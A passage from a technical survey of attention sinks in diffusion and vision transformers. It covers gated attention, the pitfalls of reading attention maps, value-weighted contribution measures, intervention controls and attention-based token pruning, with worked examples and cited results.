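It is therefore doubtful that the better scores come from moving attention sinks. A trained token can affect the picture like an extra word in the prompt, for example by nudging the model towards the images it was trained on. Replacing it with a token that has the same key but a value vector of zeros would help separate the two explanations, because that token could still absorb attention but couldn't add content.

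### Gates as an alternative

Gated attention is another way to weaken sinks. It applies its gates to the result of attention, A:

output = (A ⊙ σ(C)) · W

Here C is computed from each token's own hidden state, σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies channel by channel, and W is the usual output matrix. TSGate replaces σ(C) with σ(C + B(t)), where B(t) depends only on the noise level. Zhang and colleagues added this term because C is unreliable when the image is mostly noise.

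TSGate produced better images than plain gating even though it left stronger sinks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much of the image patches' attention goes to the text early on. At the noisiest step, in one middle layer, that share was about 31% with TSGate, 24% in the ordinary model and 15% with plain gating. Less attention to the text while the composition is forming might well make the image follow the prompt less closely. But plain gating beat the ordinary model on DPG-Bench's original prompts despite its lower share, so early attention to text can't be the whole explanation.

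The plain-gated model was also about 7% smaller than the other two, but size is unlikely to explain the gap. A version of TSGate with the extra term only in the first layer was nearly as small and scored 60.4 on those prompts, close to full TSGate's 60.7.

Two further results make it less certain why TSGate works. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of B(t) in the trained model, the score fell by 2.6 points, so the timing has some effect. But when they replaced B(t) with its average over all steps, the score fell by only 0.9, and the interval for that change included zero. Plain gating already includes a learned constant, so if a constant works almost as well as B(t), plain gating should have scored close to TSGate. The noise-level term may matter mainly during training. The gap between the two methods could also be partly due to chance, since the published intervals cover variation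 between prompts but not between training runs.

In the other result, a version of TSGate with one gate per head instead of one per channel scored 55.1 on the original prompts, about the same as the ordinary model, though it was also 13% smaller. One gate per head should be enough to let a head output very little without a sink, so the gain from gating may come less from replacing sinks than from finer control over individual channels.

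No one has yet directly compared registers with gates in an image generator, but there has been a similar comparison in vision models. According to Starodubcev and colleagues, the developers of DINOv3 compared registers with a form of gating and with an added attention bias, and chose registers.

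## How should attention maps be read when sinks are present?

An attention map for the word "cat" shows how much attention each image patch gives to that word. To draw one, you take the "cat" column of the attention matrix, keep only the rows for image patches, and arrange the values as a grid. People usually interpret the bright patches as showing where the network used the word.

Sinks can make attention maps misleading in three ways. They take up part of each patch's attention, leaving less for the words, and the amount they take varies from patch to patch. A few heads with extreme weights can skew averages over heads. A token can also receive a large weight but barely change the output because its value vector is so short.

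Some studies compute the map in the other direction, comparing the word's query with the patches' keys. If the softmax covers only the patches, a text sink has no effect on the map, but an image sink, such as FLUX.1's bottom-left patch, can appear as a bright spot in the maps of unrelated words.

### How a sink changes the ranking

The invented example below shows how two patches divide their attention.

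| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "cat" | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "mat" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All other tokens | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| "cat" as a share of "cat" and "mat" | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the raw map, patch B gives "cat" more weight than patch A does. But patch A gives "cat" three times the weight of "mat", while patch B gives the two words equal weight. Renormalising, here dividing by each patch's total for the two words, gives "cat" 0.75 in patch A and 0.50 in patch B. The ratio of two weights in the same row depends only on the difference between their scores, so the sink can't affect it.

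The ranking of patches changes only because the sink's share of attention varies between patches. If the share were the same at every patch, the raw map would be darker but have the same pattern.

Renormalising hides how much total attention the words receive. A patch that gives 0.003 to "cat" and 0.001 to "mat" also scores 0.75 for "cat", although the two words together get only 0.4% of its attention. Patch A may give 60% to the sink because it needs little from any word, which the raw weights would show.

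The result also depends on which words you compare. Suppose the prompt also contains "fur", with a weight of 0.06 at patch A and almost nothing at patch B. Over three words, "cat" scores 0.43 at A and 0.50 at B, so B again has the higher score.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues tested a similar correction in FLUX.1-schnell in *ConceptAttention* (2025). They ran 4,276 photographs through the model, drew a map for the object in each one, and compared the patches that scored above the map's average with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The overlap was 49.9% with the query-key scores, and rose to 59.9% when they applied a softmax at each patch over the object's name and a few background words, such as "grass" and "sky". The softmax removes anything that raises or lowers all the words' scores at a patch by the same amount. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of sinks, so they may account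 for little of the gain.

A safer figure shows the sink's share as a second map beside the word's map, along with the total for padding and template tokens. A reader could then see that patch A's 0.75 comes from only 8% of its attention. The main drawback is memory use, because fast attention software never stores the full matrix. In SD3 that matrix would have nearly 20 million entries per head, though storing only the text-token columns would take about 1.4 million.

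Brightness isn't comparable between denoising steps either. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that in Qwen-Image, the average prompt token's share of attention falls from about 0.9% at the noisiest step to 0.4% near the end. The template tokens' share falls too, so the attention must be moving to image patches.

### Averages over heads

Li and colleagues found that sink heads are rare in FLUX.1 and Z-Image. When maps for a word such as "cat" are averaged across heads, sink heads add almost nothing if the sink is another token, so including them makes the average slightly darker. They distort the average more when "cat" itself is the sink.

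Suppose a layer has 24 heads. In 23 of them, the attention weight on "red" is 0.02 from patches on a red car and 0.005 from other patches, a ratio of four to one. In the last head, "red" is a sink and gets 0.60 from every patch. Averaged over all 24 heads, the weight is 0.044 from patches on the car and 0.030 from the others, a ratio of only 1.5 to one.

Sinks can fall on meaningful words in real descriptions. *RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) looked for sinks in 1,000 short descriptions of objects in photographs, counting a text token as a sink if its average attention mass was ten times the mean. About 77% of the sinks were stop words, such as "a" and "with", but 10% were colour words and another 10% were other meaningful words.

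Looking at heads separately avoids the problem, but FLUX.1 has 1,368 heads and typically runs for 28 steps, which gives more than 38,000 maps for each word, so it is easy to find one that supports almost any interpretation. You could instead publish two averages, one with the sink heads and one without. Li and colleagues found nearly the same sink heads for short and long prompts, so one list of sink heads per model should be enough. The average without sink heads is incomplete, though, because those heads also collect useful information from ordinary tokens.

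Another option is to take the median over heads. In Qwen-Image, the prompt receives 4.6% of the patches' attention on average, but the median over heads, blocks and steps is 2.7%.

Averages over layers have a similar weakness, because they can include layers that add nothing useful to the map. When Kukleva and colleagues used the video generator Mochi to locate objects, leaving out the first 60% of its blocks didn't change the accuracy.

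### Adding words that attract attention

Kukleva and colleagues also tested a way to correct the maps. They added stop words and colour words to a description, computed a map for every token, discarded the maps for all stop words and added words, and averaged the rest. They took the brightest point in the averaged map as the object's predicted location and used a segmentation model to turn that point into a mask.

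The table shows Mochi's results on 30 videos with 244 descriptions. The mask score combines the predicted mask's overlap with the true mask and the accuracy of the predicted outline.

| Added to the description | Point inside the object | Mask score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | 54.4 |
| A description of the scene | 60.6% | 48.9 |
| Random vectors | 65.5% | 56.2 |
| Stop words | 67.2% | 56.8 |
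| Stop words and colours | 68.9% | 57.6 |

Random vectors gave more than half of the improvement in the first column, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on what the added words mean. The differences between the last three rows are small, since one percentage point is only two or three descriptions. The correction also helped with still images, raising the average overlap in SD3.5 from 46.9% to 52.6% on one test set.

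Filtering out every sink can discard a word you need. If "red" is a sink, for example, you lose the word that distinguishes the red car from the blue one. The added colour words guard against this. In about 89% of cases where a colour word was a sink, the added words became the sink instead, and the original word's map became specific again.

These maps come from a separate copy of the text tokens that doesn't influence the image. They can show where the red car is, but not whether the generator used the word "red" to draw it.

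### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

The length of a token's weighted value vector is a better measure of its contribution than the weight alone:

contribution of token j to patch i = Aᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼ‖

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed this kind of measure for language models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), on language models that generate text by diffusion, shows with an inequality why a head that attends mainly to short value vectors can output only a little:

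‖Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖

Suppose the sink in the cat example has a value vector of length 0.1, and the value vector for "cat" has length 1. At patch A, the sink contributes 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, the same as "cat", although the sink's weight is ten times as large.

In real generators the correction can be much smaller. Kukleva and colleagues measured an average value-vector length of 95.5 for sinks and 126.3 for meaningful words. With those lengths, the sink's lead over "cat" at patch A falls only from 10 times to 7.6 times. Value weighting should make a bigger difference in Mochi, where Wen and colleagues found much shorter value vectors at the sinks.

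The calculation takes little compute, since it needs only one extra number per token and head. But the measure doesn't account for direction, so two tokens with equal weights and exactly opposite value vectors both count in full, even though they cancel out. The lengths are also hard to compare between heads, because the matrix that combines the heads can enlarge one head's output and shrink another's.

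### Comparing attention outputs

The main method in *ConceptAttention* makes its maps from attention outputs instead of reading the weights directly. Helbling and colleagues add tokens for words such as "cat" and "sky", which attend to the image patches and to one another. The patches don't attend to these tokens, so adding them doesn't change the image. The map for "cat" comes from the dot product between the "cat" token's attention output and each patch's output. A sink with a short value vector has little influence on either output, even if its weight is large.

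With a softmax over words, this gave an overlap of 71.0% on the 4,276 photographs, compared with 59.9% for the query-key maps. On photographs with several kinds of object, the overlap was 51.4%, compared with 27.0%. Comparing value vectors directly gave only about 30% on the first set, so the improvement depends on using the attention outputs. *MMDiff* (2026) adopted the same method, partly because averaging over all text tokens, including articles and punctuation, blurs the map.

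The method takes a little extra computation, and the user has to choose the words. A patch on a cat may have a cat-like output because it attended to "cat", to a template token or to neighbouring patches, so output maps are better for locating the cat than for identifying which token made the patch's output cat-like.

### When a clean map is misleading

Registers remove the bright background specks from the attention maps of vision transformers, but a clean map isn't necessarily an accurate one. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. These models have a class token, which summarises the whole image. In the last attention layer, its output is the sum of two parts:

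output = Σ over patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ over registers aⱼvⱼ

The usual attention map shows only the patch weights aᵢ, so it explains the output well when the patch part dominates and poorly when the register part does.

To test whether the output depends more on the registers or the patches, Lappe and Giese zeroed all attention to one or the other and compared the result with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced almost the same relations between images as the full output. In the largest model, the registers reproduced these relations better than the patches did. A classifier trained on the full output also performed poorly in the two larger models when given only the patches' contribution.

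For one image with a clean map, the patch part and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so they were almost at right angles. The map showed which patches the class token attended to, but their combined contribution had almost no bearing on the direction of the output. Lappe and Giese note that not every image is this extreme.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the result from Sun, Chen and colleagues that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the registers' contents with averages. The reason may be that the class token also carries its earlier state past the last attention layer. Lappe and Giese left that path out of this comparison, and they found that in the largest model the path contributes more than the patches do.

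This evidence comes only from vision transformers. Diffusion transformers have no class token, so the result doesn't apply directly, but they could have a similar problem. If a patch gets information about the cat from a template token or a register, even a clean attention map for "cat" won't show it.

### Checking a map by changing the network

The way to find out whether a highly attended token matters is to remove or change it and see whether the output changes. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that the class token in CLIP's last layer gives certain patches 56.5 times as much attention as ordinary ones. Yet setting two, four or eight of these patches to zero left classification accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% normally.

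Even this result needs a control that removes eight random patches instead. An image classifier can probably do without eight ordinary patches as well, so the experiment shows that the sinks are dispensable but not that they matter less than other patches.

Random controls can also reverse a conclusion. In Qwen-Image, removing random heads did far more harm than removing the heads that attend most to the template, which look especially important without that comparison.

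A control for masking the sink should also redirect as much attention as the mask does, but sometimes that is impossible. At patch A, the sink receives 0.60 of the attention and all the other tokens together receive only 0.40, so masking ordinary tokens can't redirect enough. You could instead lower the sink's weight by 0.20 and compare that with masking ordinary tokens whose weights add up to 0.20.

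After a sink is removed, it also helps to check where its attention goes. *VisiPruner* (2025) removed the image sinks, which had received 5.3% of the attention, from a language model that reads images. Text sinks took up about 95% of that share. Removing one sink may therefore shift little attention to ordinary words if another sink is available.

Interventions take much more computing than drawing a map, since you have to generate many images with and without the change. They also show only the effects you measure. Wu and Summa removed SD3's strongest sinks without reducing how well the images matched the prompt, but the images changed.

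### Pruning tokens by attention

Some methods speed up a transformer by dropping tokens that receive little attention. *Temporal Aware Pruning for Efficient Diffusion-based Video Generation* (2026) states the usual assumption, that such tokens contribute less to the output. Sinks make attention an unreliable measure of contribution, and they can also change the ranking of the other tokens.

Leaving out a sink and renormalising each row can change which token ranks higher in an attention map averaged over queries. Suppose one query gives 0.60 of its attention to a sink, 0.30 to token P and 0.10 to token Q, while another gives nothing to the sink, 0.35 to P and 0.65 to Q. On average, Q leads by 0.375 to 0.325. If you leave out the sink and renormalise each row before averaging, P leads by 0.55 to 0.45. The order of P and Q can't change within a single query, because renormalising scales both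 by the same factor.

A sink does more damage when a method keeps just enough tokens to cover a fixed share of the attention. If the target is 80% and one sink receives 60%, the method needs only another 20% from the other tokens and drops most of them.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for models that read images rather than generate them:

- *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) sets the scores of padding tokens to zero before ranking.
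- *OccamToken* (2026) adds a register to absorb the surplus attention and uses the register's own score as the threshold, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with the image.
- *SinkPruner* (2026) identifies and merges high-norm tokens separately. In one test, it dropped 88.9% of the image tokens and kept 91.8% of the full model's performance.
- *ASAP* (2026) uses the sink as a reference point and judges the relevance of other tokens by their distance from it.

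A generator can't discard patches in this way, because it has to produce an output for each one. *CoReDiT* (Li, Cheng et al., 2026) instead lets some patches skip attention in PixArt-α and fills in their outputs from neighbouring patches. In its sample images, dropping the most-attended patches badly damaged the subject, while dropping the least-attended did less harm, which supports the usual assumption. But PixArt-α's self-attention contains only image patches, so this is weak evidence about joint-attention models like SD3, where the top sinks are text tokens.

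Li, Cheng and colleagues' method skips patches that closely resemble their neighbours, as measured by cosine similarity, and cut the computation in self-attention by up to 55%. They didn't use attention for the final ranking because computing the full matrix would cancel much of the saving. PixArt-α has massive channels, which can make the cosine similarity between all patches high, so normalising the features first might improve the choice of which patches to skip.

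*Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses value-weighted attention in two image editors, FLUX.1-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. For each token of the reference photograph, Lin and colleagues add up its attention from the patches of the new image, multiply by the length of its value vector, and sum over heads and selected layers. They then keep the smallest set of tokens that covers a chosen share of the total. The ranking includes only reference tokens, so text sinks can't fill that share. They repeat the ranking at intervals because the important tokens change during denoising. The full method made generation more than 30% faster, but that figure doesn't show how much value weighting helped.

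Wu and Summa conclude that pruning methods for diffusion transformers don't need to protect sinks. But dropping a sink saves almost no computation, because it is one of 4,429 tokens in SD3. In Qwen-Image, where the template tokens seem to help preserve the object, dropping them could do harm. It therefore makes sense to keep the few sinks and rank only the other tokens for pruning. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* proposes a similar scheme but doesn't test it.
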